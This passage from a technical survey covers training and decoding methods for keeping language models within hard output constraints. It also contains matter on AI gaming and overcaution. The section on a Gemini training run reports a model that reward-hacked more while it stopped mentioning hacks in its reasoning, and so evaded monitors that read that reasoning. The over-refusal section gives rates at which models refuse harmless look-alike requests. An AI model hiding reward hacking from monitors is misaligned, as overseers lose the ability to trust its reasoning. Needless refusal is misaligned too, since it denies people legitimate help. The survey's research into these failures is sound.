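
- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates.
- Adding a likelihood loss on the preferred replies prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
- Training on a separate set of replies, which came from a range of models and which people had labelled, caused no displacement.

Filtering is a wasteful remedy if it discards 95% of the data. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more brought the problem back. Pairs with one refusal and one unsafe reply tended to have low scores. This suggests a simpler precaution for hard constraints, which is to pair a reply that follows the rule with one that breaks it.

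### Correct steps in wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can cause a similar problem without any fixed pairs. When only the final answer earns a reward, GRPO gives every token in the response the same credit, whether or not it contributed to the result. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem.

If seven of eight answers to a question are correct, GRPO's usual scaling gives each correct answer a weight of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. If all eight begin with the same correct step, the weights on that step add up to zero. If half the answers are wrong, the weights are +1 and −1, and a correct step that appears in all four wrong answers but only two of the correct ones gets a net weight of −2. Over many samples, a step loses probability only if the answers that contain it succeed less often than the others. This can happen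 to a correct approach that is hard to finish.

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how a single GRPO update on one question changed the log-probability of its correct answers, starting from the same model for each question. The log-probability barely rose for some questions and fell for others. Without the penalties on wrong answers, it often rose several times as much.

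The wrong answers to the most affected questions were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. One question was how many of the primes below 30 are odd. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it left out 29 and gave a count of eight instead of nine. GRPO penalised the correct list of primes as heavily as the mistake.

Their remedy, NTHR, scores each token of a wrong answer by how similar its hidden embedding and prediction error are to those of tokens in correct answers. It then reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. In the example about primes, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" scored high. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

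| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The gains are consistent but depend on few problems. The 3B model's whole advantage comes from one small benchmark, where NTHR solved 47.5% of the problems and GRPO solved 35%. Removing all the penalties lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average to 39.8%, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalties on wrong answers are useful.

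Another approach is to find the first mistake and penalise only what follows. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Save the Good Prefix*, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong answers and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct beginning made up 34% of the steps. On eight of 30 competition problems, a model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when continuing from one of its own correct beginnings. It had many more attempts in the second test, so some of those successes may be due to luck.

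In Liu and colleagues' method, a second model locates the first error, and the correct text before it receives a partial reward. They report that this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved in several attempts. The method suits rules for which a first error exists, but a program with an unclosed brace, for example, has no obvious point where the correct part ends.

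Rewards for correct answers normally offset some of the penalties on harmless tokens. *TTPO* (2026) applies GRPO only to answers it classifies as wrong, so it loses this offset. It therefore penalises only half of each answer's tokens, mainly the least likely ones, on the assumption that tokens the model gives high probability are usually correct in their context.

### Collapse in agents that use tools

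Correct and incorrect outputs share beginnings more often when a model uses a search engine, because a good first search can still lead to a wrong answer. Deng, Li and colleagues studied models that write a query, read the results and then either search again or answer, in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (December 2025). With GRPO, training collapsed within 300 steps for all four versions of Qwen2.5 they tried.

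In the run they describe in most detail, the collapse had three phases. The probability of correct responses first stayed flat while rewards rose. It then declined slowly between about steps 60 and 120, while rewards kept rising. Finally, it dropped sharply, gradients grew very large, and the model began to write nonsense.

By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. Penalizing those responses therefore also penalized good searches, and the probability of the first search declined faster than that of the next action. Search results also contain text unlike the model's own, which lowers the probability of whatever the model writes next. According to Deng and colleagues, unlikely responses produce larger gradients, so each decline makes the next one worse.

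Their remedy compares each token's probability before and after an update. If an action in a response with an average or better reward has become less likely overall, an added loss penalises the falls in its individual tokens:

loss = Σ max(0, log p_old(token) − log p_new(token))

With a weight of 0.2 on this loss, training no longer collapsed. A weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse by about 20 steps. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 44.1% for the 3B instruction-tuned model and 48.0% for the 7B base model, up from 33.6% and 35.0% at GRPO's best checkpoints before it collapsed. PPO, which was more stable than GRPO, reached 43.1% on the 7B base model, so the gain over the best standard method there was only 4.9 percentage points.

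*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) adds up the credit on the tokens that form tool calls. It proves that, within a group of answers to one prompt, the total is negative exactly when wrong answers contain more of these tokens per turn than correct ones. This can happen even if most answers are correct. Models also tend to retry failed calls, which makes wrong answers longer, and a loss that averages over tokens gives longer answers more weight. In 73.6% of batches, this weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative.

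When the average credit of a prompt's tool-call tokens is negative, the paper's method, TACA, raises the credit of all of them by the same amount to bring the average to zero. It also compares the rewards of answers with and without tools, and uses calls from earlier correct answers as examples for likelihood training. Average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. If the rule forbade certain tool calls, such as deleting files, the adjustment would need care because it would also weaken the penalty on those calls.

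### Harmless requests that look harmful

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a problem called over-refusal. For example, the rule permits a helpful reply to "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a program, but the training makes that reply less likely.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, reproduced the problem by fine-tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful requests and of harmless look-alikes rose together. The two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, but the models also refused more than 20% of the look-alikes. During training, the smallest model's probability of refusing ordinary requests reached about 10%.

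They explain this with the gradients of the model's logits. If two prompts have similar gradients, a training step that makes a refusal more likely for one also makes it more likely for the other. The gradients for harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes were highly similar from the start and stayed that way, so ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the models to separate them.

Lu and colleagues' method, DCR, adds a stage before safety training. In this stage, a contrastive loss on the hidden embeddings of a middle layer pulls requests of the same kind together and pushes harmful requests away from harmless look-alikes. The push is stronger for pairs that the model separates poorly. The later layers stay frozen. Under several simplifying assumptions, Lu and colleagues prove that this lowers an upper bound on the gradient similarity, and they also measured a drop in the similarity itself.

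The table shows how often each model helped with look-alike requests, averaged over the four benchmarks not used for training, and how often its replies to harmful requests were safe.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B, helped | Safe | Qwen2.5-7B, helped | Safe | Llama-3-8B, helped | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 78% | 72% | 72% | 95% | 82% | 93% |
| With look-alikes added to the training data | 78% | 77% | 78% | 95% | 82% | 91% |
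| SCANS (adjusts activations) | 88% | 65% | 83% | 94% | 88% | 88% |
| Surgical (removes a refusal direction) | 68% | 78% | 88% | 93% | 79% | 91% |
| DCR | 88% | 81% | 88% | 94% | 92% | 91% |

DCR had the best or joint best helpfulness on each model, with little or no loss of safety. Adding the same look-alikes to ordinary safety training helped much less, so the contrastive stage itself seems to matter. But Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39% with DCR, and a judge model chose the two larger models' DCR replies over their replies after ordinary safety training in only about 46% of comparisons.

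### A few tokens can account for most of the fall

A model can write better replies after training even though the preferred replies in its training data have become less likely. Im, Danieli and colleagues offer an explanation in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (July 2026). They measured how DPO changed the log-probability of each token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changes were between −2.5 and +2.5, but the token that fell furthest in each reply typically fell by about 10.

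If 199 tokens in a 200-token reply each gain 0.02 in natural log-probability and the remaining one loses 10, the total falls by about 6. The reply becomes about 400 times less likely, although almost every token in it has become more likely. A model trained this way might write a very similar reply with one word changed.

Im and colleagues trace displacement to the fact that DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two replies. Suppose that replies A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that training prefers B to A. If A and B both become less likely, C must gain, although no comparison involved it. Their remedy adds a penalty on changes in the pair's total probability:

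penalty = λ · ( log( (p(y+) + p(y−)) / (p_ref(y+) + p_ref(y−)) ) )²

Each p is the geometric average of the reply's token probabilities, so that long replies don't dominate. The gradient of the penalty is strongest for the least likely tokens, so the penalty mainly reverses extreme falls in probability.

The table shows the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4, and its last two columns show the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

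| Model | Win rate before training | DPO | DPO with the penalty | Benchmarks, DPO | Benchmarks, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

The penalty improved both measures on all three models. (The paper puts Llama's gain in win rate over DPO at more than 20%, but these figures give 15%.) Im and colleagues got mixed results when they added the penalty to SimPO. Adding a likelihood loss to DPO instead of the penalty cut Llama's win rate to 4.1%, so a remedy that protected refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment can do considerable harm elsewhere.

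Preserving the combined probability of A and B is not quite the right goal for a hard constraint that forbids A. Suppose the model originally gives A 0.4 and B and C 0.3 each. Filtering out A and renormalizing gives B and C 0.5 each. Holding the total for A and B at 0.7 would instead give B 0.7 and leave C at 0.3, which treats B as the only proper replacement for A.

### When displacement is harmless

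Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. In one experiment, OLMo's preferred output "Yes" lost most of its probability, but this went mainly to the same word with a leading space, which makes no difference to a reader. Under a hard constraint, displacement adds no violations if the probability goes to permitted outputs, though those outputs may still be worse than the preferred one.

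The risk depends on how many answers are acceptable. A request for a story has many good replies, so if training lowers the probability of one, that probability can easily move to another. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at general instruction following that displacement is often benign in that setting. Mathematics problems have few correct answers, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

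The probability of known good outputs is also an unreliable measure of success. In Deng, Ren and colleagues' experiments, training without penalties often raised the probability of correct answers the most, yet produced a less accurate model. In the refusal experiment, the loss improved while the model became less safe. Sampling new replies and checking them against the rule reveals such failures, which the training loss can hide.

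## Violations that remain after training

Checking a batch of new replies can reveal violations. If none are found, the result only sets an upper bound on their rate, so some may remain. This bound applies to prompts like those tested and to violations that the checker can recognise.

### What a clean sample proves

The earlier formula for the chance that n independent samples are all clean, (1 − ε)^n, also gives an upper bound on the violation rate ε. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for ε gives

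ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. This is why a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean samples. For 99% confidence it takes 4.6 million. If violations do turn up, the 95% bound rises to 4.7/n after one, 7.8/n after three and 17/n after ten.

The bound assumes that the developer chose the model before seeing the test results. Suppose the developer tests 20 checkpoints, each with a true rate of exactly 3/n. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one checkpoint passes without a violation is 64%. A fresh test of that checkpoint would usually find a violation, so releasing it because of the first result would be a mistake.

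Repeated samples from the same prompt are also weaker evidence than samples from different prompts. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and finds no violations in the three million replies. If one prompt in 10,000 makes the model fail every time, there is a 90% chance that the test included no such prompt. The violation rate across all prompts would then be one in 10,000, a hundred times the apparent bound of one in a million. Drawing one reply to each of three million different prompts would be a much better test, but it still wouldn't bound the violation rate on prompts an attacker might invent.

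An imperfect checker weakens the bound further. If it catches two thirds of violations and misses the rest at random, the bound rises from 3/n to 4.5/n. If it never detects a particular kind of violation, the test gives no bound for that kind.

Developers need to specify whether a violation rate applies to tokens or to whole outputs. If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being a violation, about 9.5% of 1,000-token outputs contain at least one. If violations cluster at the same average rate, fewer outputs contain any, but those that do contain more. To get violations in only one in a million outputs of this length, the chance per token has to be about one in a billion.

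When the forbidden item is a single word, a developer can calculate its probability instead of waiting for it to appear. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this for the first word of an answer. It considers the word as given, in lower case, with an initial capital and in all capitals, each with and without a leading space. It multiplies the probability of each form by the probability that the word ends there, so that "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris", and then adds up the results.

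For longer texts, a tester can estimate the expected number of violations by sampling some texts and adding up the forbidden word's probability at every position in each, whether or not the model chose it. If the word has a one-in-a-million probability at each of 1,000 positions, a single text gives the expected number of violations, 0.001, whereas counting actual violations would take thousands of texts. The method can still miss rare contexts in which the word is likely.

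### Substitutes for the forbidden form

Penalising one form of a forbidden output can move probability to another, unflagged form. In the earlier example, where P has probability 0.70, Q has 0.20 and R has 0.10, suppose that P is a forbidden word and Q is the same word with a capital letter. Deleting P and rescaling gives Q 0.67 and R 0.33. A checker that matches only P reports a drop from 70% to zero, but the word's total probability falls only from 90% to 67%.

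Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, studied this problem in translation from English to Czech. Czech words change their endings according to their grammatical role, so a ban on "pes" (dog) doesn't match "psa" or "psem". In one task, the researchers banned nearly every content word in a model's first translation and asked for a second one. They tried three methods:

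- subtracting a penalty from the logit of the token that would complete a banned word;
- dropping candidate translations that contain a banned word from the beam search;
- training the model on inputs that end with a list of words to avoid.

The table shows some of the results. BLEU here measures overlap with a large set of human translations.

| Method | Banned words still produced | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
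| None | 100% | 46.5 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 89% | 46.6 |
| Penalty of 1 | 62% | 42.6 |
| Penalty of 3 | 30% | 26.8 |
| Strictest filtering | 9% | 8.7 |
| Training, with every word listed | 12% | 13.1 |

Even the strictest filter left 9% of the banned words in place, probably because it matched specific token sequences while the count ignored capitalisation. A banned word with different capitals could therefore pass the filter and still be counted. The figures also understate the problem, because a banned word with a different ending counts as compliance.

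In a second task, less extreme than banning almost every content word, Jon and colleagues banned only the words that didn't occur in a reference translation. The trained model's BLEU rose from 46.5 to 53.4, although this comparison favors the model because the references determined which words were banned. The model still produced 8% of the banned words. Training with word stems instead of full words reduced evasion, but many cases remained.

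Training can also suppress unlisted variants, because the model represents them similarly to the listed ones. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, training with a loss based on a word list reduced toxicity more than blocking the listed words did. To see which effect dominates, a developer can check the trained model's outputs against a much longer list than the one used in training.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

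Substitution can also hide a violation from the checker without changing the violation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers didn't intend.

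*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, the frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

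If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, because the quoted comparison covers only mentions and reinforcement learning can increase hacking without the penalty.

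A penalty depends only on what the checker examines. If the checker examines the model's reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving out whatever would be penalised, and this may be easier to learn than solving the task properly. A developer who wants to use the reasoning to detect violations therefore has good reason not to penalise its content.

### Learning a secret from negative samples

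A network may have to store information about a specific string to make it unlikely, which could allow the string to resurface in another context. *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) gives the example of a model that finds and exploits a bug in a developer's code. If the developer trains the model not to do so again, the model may memorise the bug.

Roger tested whether this was possible with Pythia-160M, a language model of 160 million parameters, and invented passwords. Each password consisted of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. There were 2,560 negative passwords, each of which appeared 60 times in the training data. Training had three phases:

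1. The model learned to produce random passwords after the word "regular". No password was repeated, so it could learn the format but nothing about any particular password.
2. DPO trained the model to prefer random passwords to the negative ones after "regular". To give the negative passwords a very low probability, the model had to memorise them.
3. Likelihood training taught the model to produce 95% of the negative passwords after the word "reverse". The training from the first two phases continued at the same time.

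The remaining 5% of the negative passwords, 128 of them, had appeared only as text to avoid. After the third phase began, the model assigned these held-out passwords a higher probability than chance when the prompt was "reverse". The increase averaged 13% over eight runs and was statistically significant. Apparently, the model had partly learned a general rule that "reverse" means producing whatever "regular" suppresses.

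The effect depended on freezing half of the network during the second phase. In Roger's description of the method, this is the second half, but in the summary of the results it is the first. The stated reason fits the second half. A password memorised in the last layers would be hard to use in another context, and freezing those layers forces the network to memorise it in earlier ones, where later layers can use it differently.

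The result shows only that the effect can occur under conditions designed to produce it. It appeared in only some of the models, and only when less than a quarter of the negative passwords were held out. The 13% is a peak, measured at the point in the third phase where the held-out passwords were most likely. Measuring at the peak biases the figure slightly upwards, but random passwords measured in the same way stayed just below chance, so the bias can't explain the effect.

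The leak was tiny in practice. The measure averages over tokens, so the probability of a typical correct token rose from 3.8% to about 4.3%. A whole password became about seven times as likely, but with more than 10²² possible passwords, nobody could have found one by sampling.

A user who can see the logits might learn more, since an unusually low logit reveals that training suppressed a token. Roger recommends that developers limit the sensitive information in negative samples or show that this kind of leak is very unlikely. The advice matters most when a negative sample contains something the model didn't already know, such as a real password. Roger distinguishes such leaks from most jailbreaks, in which users recover behaviour the model learned before safety training.

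### Blocking violations during generation

A program that controls generation can give forbidden tokens a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax can't. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual method, called constrained decoding or masking:

1. The model computes probabilities for the next token.
2. A program called a completion engine checks, for each token in the vocabulary, whether the text so far plus that token would still satisfy the constraint.
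3. Tokens that fail the check get probability zero.
4. The decoder rescales the remaining probabilities and draws the next token from them.

For a single token, as in the running example, this gives exactly the filtered distribution. If the engine is correct and the decoder always reaches a valid ending, the violation rate is zero at every temperature and for every prompt, including those designed by an attacker. Sampling cannot guarantee this, no matter how many samples are free of violations.

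Checking each token doesn't always ensure a valid ending. Suppose the output must be a data record made up of `{"x":`, a whole number and a closing brace. Every additional digit is valid, so the model can keep writing digits until it reaches its length limit and leave out the brace. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) solves this by also blocking any token that would leave too little space to complete a valid output. When only one token is left, only the brace is allowed.

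Backtracking lets the model generate text freely and, when a forbidden phrase appears, resamples its first token. It needs only a checker for complete words or phrases.

The Antislop sampler of Paech and colleagues works this way, but it can still let the phrase through, which a hard constraint does not allow. It multiplies the token's probability by 10^(−10s), where the strength s ranges from 0 to 1. If the decoder draws the same token again, the sampler keeps the phrase to avoid an endless loop. At a strength of 0.2, the multiplier is one in 100, so a token with probability 0.99 would still come back about half the time if the other tokens kept their original probabilities. Only a strict ban on the token would guarantee that the phrase never appears.

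### How blocking changes the distribution

Blocking can move a model far from its filtered distribution, even when it changes only a few tokens. Suppose the forbidden word is again "catatonic" and "cat" has probability 0.2 at some point in a text. The table shows the resulting share of permitted words that begin with "cat", both when "atonic" is unlikely to follow "cat" and when it is very likely to. In this example, backtracking means banning "cat" at that position after the model has written "catatonic".

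| Chance of "atonic" after "cat" | Masking "atonic" | Backtracking | Filtered distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 18% | 18.4% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 2% | 2.4% |

In the second row, when the model generates "cat", it is almost always as the first token of "catatonic". Masking leaves "cat" as common as before and then forces a continuation that had low probability, perhaps a sentence about a cat. Such sentences become eight times as common as they should be. Backtracking comes much closer to the filtered distribution here because it lets the model resample the first token. Over a whole text it can still distort the distribution, since it doesn't resample earlier words that made "catatonic" likely.

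To reproduce the filtered distribution exactly, the decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the finished text will comply if the model chooses that token. In the earlier example of replies that begin with X or Y, this gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for X and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for Y, so X gets its correct share of one in six. Masking removes only tokens that make compliance impossible, so it leaves X at one half, as targeted negative training does.

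Sequential Monte Carlo, used in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, can correct this by generating many texts in parallel. Each partial text has a weight, which falls when the mask removes much of the probability at a step. In the example, texts beginning with X get a weight of 0.2 and those beginning with Y keep a weight of 1. Resampling in proportion to these weights brings the share of texts beginning with X back to about one in six. With only a few texts, the correction is noisy, and all of them may follow a bad path before their weights fall.

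The other approach estimates the chance of compliance in advance. This is intractable for a large language model, but a hidden Markov model makes it manageable. Such a model generates text from a hidden state that has a limited number of values and depends only on the previous state. A program can therefore merge all beginnings that lead to the same state, much like the earlier calculation for exactly one of three bits. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* combines this model with a finite automaton, a simple machine that tracks how much of the rule a text has satisfied.

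Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, also use hidden Markov models to enforce rules that a finite automaton can check. They write that existing methods for such rules either distort the distribution or are inefficient. Their method runs in polynomial time and has theoretical guarantees under what they call mild assumptions.

### What blocking costs and what it misses

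A simple completion engine for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens performs 50 million checks to write 1,000 tokens, although better algorithms avoid most of them. Searching for a long list of phrases takes little computation by comparison. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) cites the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which combines all the phrases into one automaton and reads the text once, storing only its current state. Most of the computation in backtracking goes to regenerating text, which can happen hundreds of times in one output when the list is long, and this is why the Antislop sampler was so slow.

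Backtracking also conflicts with showing users the text as the model writes it, because the program can't take back words that a user has already seen. To backtrack, the program has to delay the text by at least the length of a banned phrase. If it only needs to stop the phrase from appearing in full, it can show the beginning and withhold the part that would complete it, but it can't then rewrite the beginning.

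*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of blocking words in the game of Taboo, in which a player must describe a word without using five related words. The study used 194 Italian cards and two models, Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A description failed if it contained a forbidden word, a word with the same root or the word the other player had to guess.

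| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Masking fixed in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking after each word | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Steering internal activations | 55.7% | – | – |

Without any constraint, Gemma followed all the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions. Steering, which pushed the model's activations away from directions associated with the forbidden words, did much worse than telling the model what to avoid.

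Almost all the failures under masking and backtracking were descriptions that contained the answer. The program blocked the listed words almost perfectly, but the list left out the answer, and the prompt didn't say that the answer was also forbidden. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, blocking gave a worse overall result than the instruction alone, under which the only failures were words that shared a root with a forbidden one.

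The fixed mask also had the same drawback as token banning, because it blocked every token that formed the beginning of a forbidden word's stem, as well as tokens that began with the stem. Backtracking avoided this problem by waiting until a word was complete.

Blocking did not seem to make the descriptions less informative. When Gemma predicted the answers from its own descriptions, its top ten predictions included the right word for 17.0% of the descriptions written with backtracking and 11.3% of those written with the instruction alone. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking obvious words leads to more precise paraphrases. Some of the difference could also come from descriptions that gave away the answer.

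### When to combine blocking with training

Blocking alone works best when a program can check the rule exactly, the model rarely breaks it and the developer controls every copy of the model. Training is essential when users can download the weights and run them without the blocking program, and for rules about meaning, where a checker may recognise only some violations. In intermediate cases, each method can reduce the other's main weakness.

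Training reduces the distortion that masking causes. If a mask blocks tokens only when no permitted output can follow, and the decoder always reaches a valid ending, masking never lowers the probability of a permitted output. Masking and filtering both redistribute the unmasked model's violation probability, v, among permitted outputs, but in different proportions, so the total variation distance between their results is at most v. If training reduces violations to 0.1%, the masked and filtered distributions therefore differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. Training also reduces how often a backtracking program has to go back.

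Because the sampler can block the violations that remain, training can stop before it damages the model. With final token preference optimization, for example, a developer could use the default settings, which preserved writing quality. The sampler would then have about a sixth as many patterns to correct as with the untrained model.

Filtering a trained model's outputs adds little if training and the filter rely on the same imperfect checker. Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are forbidden and the checker catches 90% of them. Perfect training against this checker removes the violations it catches, and the remaining 1% becomes about 1.1% of outputs after rescaling. A filter that uses the same checker then changes nothing, because the checker misses all the remaining violations. A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches violations the first one misses.

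Developers should also measure the violation rate with the blocking program switched off. When it is on, a checker that uses the same rule will find no violations, no matter how many the model generates. The blocked attempts show which violations the model still tends to produce, and they can serve as on-policy negative samples for further training.
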